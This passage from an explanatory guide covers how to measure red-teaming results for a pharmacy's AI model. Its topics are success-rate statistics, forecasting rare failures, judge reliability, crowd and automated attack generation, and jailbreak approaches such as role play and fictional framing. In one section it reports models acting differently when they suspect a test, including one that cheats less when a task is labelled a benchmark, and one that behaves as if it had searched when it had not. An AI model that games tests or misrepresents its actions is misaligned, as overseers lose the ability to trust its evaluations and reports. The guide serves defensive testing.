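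The last two answers treat each approach's observed success rate as its true rate, which is risky after only 25 tries. The approach that succeeded nine times in 25 could have a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The team also singled it out because it had done well, so luck probably helped. Another 50 tries would give a fairer estimate.

For goal A, the best-of-k figures are more relevant than the 2%, because the threat model includes a neighbour who has several evenings to keep trying. For goal B, the team mostly needs a one-shot rate, since a worried customer may ask once and act on the answer. The team should separately report a best-of-k rate for customers who keep pushing after a refusal, with k set to the number of times they might plausibly ask.

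The plan requires a delay after any confirmed leak, so these rates don't change the decision to delay the launch. At these rates, though, a smaller test could easily have missed the problem. Ten attempts, each using an approach chosen at random, would have had an 82% chance of finding nothing.

The one-shot rate also depends on which approaches the testers thought of. Without the approach that worked nine times, they would have had 11 successes in 975 attempts, a rate of about 1.1%. If next year's team uses a different list of approaches, it can't tell from the two rates alone whether the assistant has improved, so it needs to rerun the old list as well as try new ideas. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave unclear how they calculated their rates, and that other researchers usually can't correct the problem without detailed logs. The pharmacy's log has an entry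 for every attempt, so anyone with access can recalculate the rates.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose none of the 300 attempts at goal B produces bad advice. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that even less likely, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. For any test with no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

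If 3,000 of the assistant's 30,000 weekly conversations concern doses, a rate just below 1% would mean nearly 30 bad answers a week, which managers may not realize from the percentage alone. A test with no successful attacks can't rule out that rate. The plan allows up to three successes, and three would raise the upper bound to about 2.6%.

These bounds assume 300 independent attempts, but the plan has five tries at each of 60 situations. If the assistant always handles a given situation the same way, four of the five tries add no information, so the team has only 60 independent observations and the upper bound is about 5%. Because replies are partly random, the right figure is probably between 1% and 5%. Attempts also aren't independent when people learn from their failures, since their later attempts may be better.

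Different wordings are usually more informative than exact repeats. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The pharmacy could therefore phrase each of the five tries differently, as five real customers might. It would still need some exact repeats to measure how reliably a failure recurs and to calculate best-of-k rates for a fixed approach.

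Repeating a test, however many times, puts no bound on the success rate in situations the test didn't cover. A team that has tried three hundred typed questions in English has learned almost nothing about photographs of prescriptions or questions in Polish. The team should therefore report coverage, the share of relevant situations it has tried, alongside the success rate. A simple grid could list customers' ages, types of medicine, languages and conversation lengths, and mark the untested combinations, though it will omit anything nobody thought to include.

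### Measuring the attacker's time

The UK's AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, because success rates don't show how hard the testers had to work. That time rose from minutes to several hours, about 40-fold, between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. The institute's testers still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, and the strength of protection varied between companies.

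The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a useful measure if the aim is, as Microsoft's red team recommends, to make attacks cost more than they are worth. It is also easier for a manager to understand than a best-of-k rate. But the result depends heavily on who does the testing and what they have seen before, especially when there are only a few testers. It also covers only the time needed to discover a jailbreak, and if the discoverer publishes it, other people can copy it in seconds.

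The pharmacy could record how many hours each of its two security testers takes to obtain a first leak. If one stops after 16 hours without success, the pharmacy should record "more than 16 hours". Leaving that result out would make the assistant look easier to break than it is.

### Forecasting rare failures

Models from large developers answer billions of requests, so they can have serious failures that are too rare to appear in any reasonable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from requests that had not yet caused any. A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 still has a measurable chance of complying, and some requests come closer than others to getting the model to comply.

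One method estimates the chance of a harmful reply to each test request and takes the ten highest. It converts each chance p into a score, −log(−log p). These scores tend to form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. Extending the line from 1,000 test requests gives an estimate of how likely the most dangerous request among 100,000 is to get a harmful reply.

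Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. For the most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging whole answers. The researchers extrapolated at most 1,000-fold and assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests after launch as in the test, although real attackers change their requests when they meet resistance.

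Later tests of this approach have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues needed fewer samples to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each request because they created an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies more often. They corrected for this by weighting each reply, so that a reply 100 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as one hundredth of a reply. This gave usable estimates of chances around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They also found that the estimates could help predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. The pharmacy couldn't use this technique itself, because the technique requires access to the model's internal workings.

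Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) had worse results with the forecasting method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied it to real chatbot prompts labelled as toxic, and predicted the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They also showed that a forecast can be badly wrong when a rare kind of request appears after launch but not in the test. If the common requests carry little information about the rare ones, no statistical method can correct the forecast. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, which worked in small experiments. For now, a forecast of serious failures is a good reason to delay a launch, but a reassuring forecast is weak evidence of safety.

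OpenAI has tried a more direct method of predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared their predictions with what happened after release. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time and the collection 54%.

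The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst prediction, for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, was 21 times too low. The method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, except where the rates had changed substantially. Even a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

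After a few months of operation, the pharmacy could do something similar by replaying old dosing questions through each new version, with customers' permission and without their names. This would help most with goal B, because the questions would come from worried customers rather than from testers. It would reveal much less about goal A, unless somebody had already tried to steal a record.

### When a model suspects a test

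All of these rates can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Models are very good at identifying tests when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for much of the difference. Replies to replayed customer conversations looked much more like real use.

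Models may also consider whether they are being tested without anyone asking. Williams and colleagues looked for this in two groups of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. However, a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

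A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and took only a couple of days, and few real tests are labelled so plainly.

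Developers' own tests leave it unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic reviewed its automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the review linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

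It is also not obvious whether a model that suspects it is being tested will behave better or worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model may, for instance, ignore a warning because the test appears to measure whether it finishes the task. So a team can't correct its success rate by applying a standard adjustment for models' suspicion of being tested.

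The pharmacy can at least remove the obvious clues. Its invented customers should have ordinary names and plausible order histories, and its testers should copy the spelling and length of real customers' messages. The team can also send the same dosing questions in two versions, one written like a customer's message and one like an exam. If the success rates differ widely, the assistant is sensitive to the style of the test, and the team should give more weight to the realistic version. A small difference is less informative, because the assistant might have recognised both as tests.

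Goal A depends much less on what the assistant suspects, provided the order lookup checks who has logged in.

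## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The success rates so far assume that every verdict in the pharmacy's log is correct. Each verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a model, and a different judge can produce a different rate from the same replies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to eight automated judges. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Two judges each rated one model more than twice as vulnerable as the other but disagreed about which, and a human reader found little difference between the models.

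Researchers often don't say what their judges should look for. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others let the judge decide what counted as harm or borrowed a definition from earlier work, as people who reuse red-team datasets tend to do. As a result, some judges check whether the model did what it was told, while others check whether the output could hurt anyone. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two treated it as a harmless parody.

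### Four kinds of judge

Exact rules are the oldest kind and come from computer network testing. They suit goal A, revealing another customer's record, because the program that searches replies for planted values returns the same result every time.

Text-matching rules are a poor way to judge what a reply means. By 2023, researchers were counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, this rule flagged 41 of the 48 replies that the human reader counted as successes, plus 27 that the reader did not. A different rule, tested in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

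Human raters have also been part of AI safety testing from early on, because people have to label the examples that classifiers learn from. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had them rate attacks on an AI assistant. Human raters suit goal B, dosing advice that breaks the pharmacy's policy, because a pharmacist can tell a dangerous dose from an unusual one. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

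A classifier is trained on labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. Researchers were using classifiers to detect toxic text by 2020, and Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for chatbot conversations, in 2023. Classifiers are cheap enough for very large tests, but the harm has to fit one of their categories. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the 35 successful attempts it missed in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The pharmacy is unlikely to find a classifier trained on its own rule against working out a dose for an individual.

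Since 2023, researchers have also used general language models as judges, giving them the reply and a written rubric. This suits goal B when there are too many replies for pharmacists to read, because the rubric can contain the pharmacy's own policy. In the same comparison, the judge that agreed most with the human reader was a general model that answered yes or no to stated criteria, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). The cutoff for success can still change the result. When another model judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

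None of these methods has replaced the others. Of the 76 papers, 39 used classifiers, 35 used general models, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human raters, often in combination.

### Disagreement among raters

How often two pharmacists agree will depend on what they are reading. For *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians separately labelled 1,200 chatbot replies to people who said they planned to treat themselves. They agreed on 92.2%, and nearly three quarters of their disagreements involved a middle category between safe and unsafe. Agreement was much lower in *DisaBench* (2026), where people rated replies for harm to disabled people. Raters disputed 27.2%, and their average kappa was 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and least on whether a reply expressed pity.

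Written criteria seem to help annotators agree. Three annotators who followed an explicit criterion in *JailMeter* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reported only 0.55, but it chose borderline prompts that a classifier had got wrong, so the difference may be due as much to the choice of cases as to the instructions.

Sometimes one rater is stricter than another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 replies in a set as harmful and another marked 103. A model judge marked 163, so it looked accurate compared with the first person and overcautious compared with the second. Under the pharmacy's plan, a third pharmacist settles disagreements, so each reply gets a single answer. The team should still report the first two pharmacists' separate rates, because the gap between them shows how much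 the result depends on who rated the replies.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the pharmacy later collects 3,000 replies for goal B and uses a model judge because its pharmacists can't read them all. Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Flagged replies are either real failures or false alarms, so

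observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge flags 12% of the replies, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies, the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 4.9%. Out of 3,000 replies, the judge flags 360. About 146 replies are real failures, and the judge catches 132 of them. The other 228 flagged replies are harmless.

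The same judge would flag about 24 replies in a test of 300 even if the assistant never gave bad advice. The pharmacy plans to delay the launch if more than three of 300 attempts succeed, so a manager who used the judge's raw count would delay every launch indefinitely.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval matters because the team estimates TPR and FPR from a sample of human-labelled replies. If the judge wrongly flags eight of 100 harmless replies in that sample, its real FPR could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. Even if the TPR is exactly 90%, the true rate for goal B could then be between zero and about 9%. With 1,000 harmless replies, that range narrows to roughly 3% to 7%.

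Very small samples can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a correction that relied on only three labels of one kind made three of four rates negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell failures from harmless replies. TPR and FPR are then almost equal, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

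A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems really fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures that the judge flags (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
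| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed failure rate | 46% | 60% |

Accuracy counts missed failures and false alarms equally, but missed failures lower the observed failure rate and false alarms raise it. The judge misses more failures from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, so the observed rates of two equally unsafe systems differ by 14 points.

In practice, a judge's accuracy can vary widely with the model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard's agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.12 on Qwen3-8B's replies to 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B's. A team that measures its judge's errors on one model and applies the correction to another may therefore make the comparison between them less accurate.

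### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, argues that automated judges are barely better than guessing in adversarial tests. It is based on 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. Of the five attacks, one repeated the plain request, two added text optimised by a program, one made random changes to the characters over many tries, and one used a second model to rewrite the request. The audit tested four specialised safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

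The judges' average accuracy was in the mid-50s on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. Changing the cutoff between harmful and harmless did not help much. Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's replies to plain requests and up to 58% of the larger Gemma's.

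Even when averaged, the four judges' scores showed no clear relationship to the human ratings. For some harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Voting can cancel out mistakes that judges make independently, but these judges tended to make the same mistakes. When three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too.

These errors also changed which attack looked best. On the smallest model, the attack with random character changes had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. That attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so there are many chances for a false alarm.

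The audit's results apply to a narrower set of replies than its title suggests. To save labelling time, the researchers first ran another automated judge, StrongREJECT, and labelled only the replies it flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. Leaving out easy replies can make a judge look much less accurate. In data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed with the human reader on 92% of all 1,040 replies, but on only about a third of the 112 replies where the eight judges did not all agree.

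*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a single judge that gave five verdicts on each reply. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 79% of the sampled replies where all five verdicts matched, but on only 56% where they were split, which was no better than chance.

The audit also appears to have two percentages the wrong way round. It describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The researchers rated replies from 1 to 5, counted 3 and above as harmful, and report that the number of replies falls as the score rises. If so, the top three scores can't account for more than 60% of the replies, which rules out 78%. On this reading, nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

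The researchers didn't label the unflagged replies, so they couldn't tell how many real failures StrongREJECT had missed. They corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed failures, so the corrected rates may be too low. The audit is good evidence that a red team shouldn't trust a flag until somebody has read the reply, but it doesn't show that judges do no better than chance on all the replies in an ordinary test.

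### Studies with better results

Llama Guard 3, which did badly in the audit, did well in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it matched the consensus of human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five of its mistakes were false alarms. The result closest to the pharmacy's needs is from *TAF-MED*, where GPT-4o matched the physicians' final labels on 94.3% of 1,200 replies. The physicians had rated nearly half of those replies unsafe, so GPT-4o couldn't have scored so well by calling everything safe. It did much worse on the middle category, where the physicians had also disagreed most. These results can be consistent with the audit, because neither study restricted its main sample to replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, and *TAF-MED* used a different kind of judge on a narrower subject.

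*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents software that alters a reply and checks whether the judge's verdict changes only when it should. The team tested four general models as judges, using 10 to 16 items from each of four benchmarks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the judges gave the expected verdict 50% to 62% of the time after changes to spacing and layout, compared with 72% after paraphrasing. But they gave it only 68% of the time on exact duplicates, so layout probably explains a small part of the errors.

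Results were better on records of agents at work, where Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the four judges. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 91% of 32 altered transcripts correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 81% correctly, a difference of three transcripts. Claude missed 31% of the violations and Gemini wrongly flagged 25% of the acceptable transcripts, so they would produce different success rates despite having the same accuracy. The best panel of three judges did no better than the best single judge.

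*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to judge attacks on the same three models. All three judges agreed on the four successes in 15 conversations. They disagreed mainly over whether a refusal was flat or had acknowledged the topic, which doesn't affect the number of successes. Their agreement on the successes is encouraging, but nobody labelled the replies by hand, and the Coin Flip audit found judges that agreed with each other but were wrong.

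### Failures that judges miss

A judge can agree with a better one on most replies and still never detect a successful attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several models sort 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with a stronger judge on 78% of them, mainly because most were clear refusals. But Llama labelled no replies as compliance. The stronger judge labelled 128, most of which Llama had classed as evasions, apparently because the attacks had disguised harmful answers as fiction or history. Counting the labels in each category would have revealed the problem.

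A rubric can hide failures too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their company's assistant for ordering food and drink. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The model judge often recorded such problems, but its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In a larger set of conversations, the judge put 113 of its 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts under tone of voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores. The correction formula can't correct the results of such a test, because a judge that flags nothing gives no information about how much it has missed.

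Judging Goal A from the conversation alone has a similar weakness, because the reply may not mention what the assistant looked up or changed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that model judges were good at specific checks on coding agents, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to follow a whole task through a long log. The pharmacy should therefore keep using its short program to flag lookups of other people's records, rather than rely on a model to find them in the transcript.

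For goal B, omissions may be the hardest failures to detect. The pharmacy's policy requires the assistant to send anyone who has taken too much medicine to emergency help, and a friendly, accurate reply can still leave that out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges performed at or slightly above chance at spotting incomplete medical answers. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and pooling the judges' verdicts did not improve agreement. GPT-4o's good results in *TAF-MED* are therefore a reason to try a model judge on dangerous content, but not to rely on one for omissions.

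### A procedure for the pharmacy

The chief pharmacist should first write a rubric that turns each dosing rule into a yes-or-no question, including whether the reply left out a required warning. It should also include examples of replies that only just pass or fail, and a category for harms that the rules don't mention. Two pharmacists can try the rubric on about 50 replies from the free exploration period, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording. After that, the rubric, the judge's exact model version and any cutoff should stay fixed until the count is finished.

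For the planned 300 attempts at goal B, pharmacists read every reply, so no model judge is necessary. For the later batch of 3,000, they need to label a sample by hand for each version of the assistant and each class of attack. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) recommends checking at least 10% of replies in tests of small models. The paper's judge agreed least with people on the most vulnerable models, and its stated confidence didn't indicate this. The pharmacists shouldn't see the model judge's verdict before giving their own, since it may influence them.

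The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag. In a random sample of 300, only about 15 would be real failures, which is too few to measure the TPR well. The pharmacists could instead read all 360 flagged replies and one in ten of the 2,640 unflagged ones, counting each of these unflagged replies ten times. They would probably find only one or two missed failures among them, so the estimate of how many failures the judge misses would still be rough.

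The team can then calculate the true and false positive rates and use them to correct the attack success rate separately for each version and class of attack. It can report the raw rate, the corrected rate and the confidence interval for the corrected rate. If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, the pharmacists need to label more replies before anyone uses the result to approve a launch.

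Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of how many replies are failures but doesn't show which ones, so a person has to confirm every serious finding. For goal A, a security tester checks the leaked value against the test database and the list of lookups. For goal B, a pharmacist can read the 360 flagged replies in 18 hours, at three minutes each. If the judge's error rates are as estimated, about 228 of those replies will be harmless, and the engineers won't have to deal with them.

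## Scaling up with more people and with automation

Six people can make the pharmacy's 700 planned attempts by hand. For the later batch of 3,000 dosing questions, the pharmacy needs either many more testers or a program that writes questions. Red teams have tried both since 2022. New testers can bring languages, jobs and experiences that the first team lacks, and a program can keep making attempts long after a person would have given up. But both crowds and programs produce many repeated attempts, and somebody still has to deal with the results.

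### Paid crowds

For its 2022 campaign, Anthropic recruited 307 of the 324 testers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the other 17 on Upwork, a site for freelancers. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At that rate, the 38,961 attack conversations would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, not counting the cost of reviewing them.

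The testers didn't know which model they were attacking. Ganguli and colleagues assigned them at random to models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size came as a plain language model, one given examples of good behaviour in its prompt, one that picked the least harmful of sixteen replies, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that kind of training, people choose between two replies, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly.

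Only the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. At 52 billion parameters, they were about as hard to attack as the models that chose among sixteen replies. But these results come from the scoring model, and the reinforcement training had rewarded the models for high scores from that same model. When testers rated their own success, size made no clear difference for any of the models.

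The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. About two thirds of the 115 people who answered a survey had at least a college degree, twice the national share. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found a class of successful attacks, based on role play, that was missing from the crowd's published data.

### Public events

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could try to break language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called it the first public red-teaming assessment of its kind. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. That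 was seven times as many people as Anthropic had used. They held fewer than half as many conversations, because the event lasted two and a half days and each visitor had less than an hour.

The organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, such as asking for a story or sounding like an authority on the subject. The organisers concluded that innocent users could lead a model into a wrong answer in the same way, by mentioning what they already believed. For example, a pharmacy customer who writes confidently that two tablets are the normal dose might, if mistaken, lead the model to confirm the wrong dose.

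The event could not show which developer had the safest model. The published conversations didn't identify the developers. The systems also weren't comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

A year later, the organisers at DEF CON set a harder task, which *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes. Participants had to show that an open model called OLMo systematically failed to match its documentation, so one bad reply was not enough. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports.

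One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation could be read as promising legal advice. They showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes got it wrong, so the developer changed the documentation to rule out that use. While checking reports, the developer's panel also found a fault in its own set-up that made jailbreaks easier. When the safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again, with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the reply.

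Governments began running public exercises in late 2024. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organise the 2023 event, worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software from four suppliers in a three-day exercise at a security conference. Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's government on tests for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

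Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose making such exercises a regular public service. They argue that developers employ most of the people who can red-team at scale, and that companies building on rented models may trust the developer's tests. Public exercises could give smaller companies testing they cannot afford, done by people who know the local language and customs. This would suit the pharmacy chain, as long as strangers saw only the test copy and its invented customers.

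The evidence for the proposal is still thin. The paper describes how the three exercises worked but gives no success rates or comparison with an in-house team, and several of its authors belong to the organisations that ran them. Enrolment figures also overstate participation in public events. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that only 217 of 504 registered players took part in a ten-day contest in September 2025. About 98% of the active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Some of that drop is probably due to players running out of time or interest.

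Prize money can produce far more attempts. Gray Swan (2025), which runs contests in breaking AI models, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful actions, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The $171,800 in prizes works out at less than $3 per success. A developer would struggle to buy attacks for less, although it would also have to pay someone to sort them.

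A small group can sometimes add more than a large one if its members have experienced the harm firsthand. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people affected by stereotypes each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get harmful replies from a model. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. The testers found the work demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop early. For the pharmacy, the equivalent testers might be patients who take six medicines a day, or parents who have had to calculate a child's dose at night.

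### Programs that write their own tests

A few months before Anthropic published the results from its crowd, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described a way to test without a crowd. One model wrote a question, the chatbot under test replied, and a classifier checked whether the reply was offensive. Most later systems also save failures that differ from those they already have and use them to guide the next questions.

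Applied to the pharmacy's goal B (dosing advice that breaks the policy), the loop would work like this:

1. Propose: a model writes a message from a customer who has missed a dose.
2. Try: the program sends it to the test copy of the assistant and records the reply.
3. Judge: a second model applies the pharmacists' rubric.
4. Keep what is new: if the reply breaks a rule in a way the program hasn't seen before, the program stores the case and asks for more situations that explore the same weakness.

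Perez and colleagues first had a model write questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000, of which 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever the chatbot gave an offensive reply. This raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the model kept returning to one topic that worked. A penalty for straying too far from the original questions reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

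Running the same loop with other instructions showed that the chatbot gave out real telephone numbers, including those of hospitals, as its own and repeated private text from its training data. In longer conversations, one offensive reply tended to lead to another, so Perez and colleagues recommended ending such conversations early.

### Attacks that are both varied and effective

The trade-off between success and variety occupied researchers for the next two years. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to escape it by separating the choice of goal from the attack. At OpenAI, they had a model generate thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. They then trained an attacker to achieve these goals, using the reward

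reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

Because the terms are multiplied, an attacker that scores close to zero on success or novelty earns almost nothing, however well it does on the rest. Closeness applies only to the first attack in a series, and keeps the attacker near the goal it was given. Novelty applies to the later attacks:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

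A program measures similarity by turning each attack into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. One version first removes the part of each list that reflects the topic, so the attacker gets little reward for reusing a trick on a new topic. The brevity term discourages the attacker from padding its attacks with irrelevant words to make them look different.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attacks per goal. Higher variety numbers mean the attacks were less alike.

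| How the attacker worked | Variety | Replies flagged by a general safety filter | Replies that met the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an example, with no attack training | 0.24 | 1% | Not reported |
| Trained only to trigger the filter | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Trained also to avoid its earlier attacks | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Trained on specific goals | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| Specific goals, with novelty rewarded over several tries | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
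| The same, with novelty in style only | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

The method kept most of the attacks' success, as judged by the general filter, and made the attacks much more varied. But the attackers seldom achieved their assigned goals. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attackers had difficulty satisfying both judges and often satisfied only the filter. A pharmacy tester could fail in the same way by trying to get a wrong dose for a child and only getting the assistant to swear.

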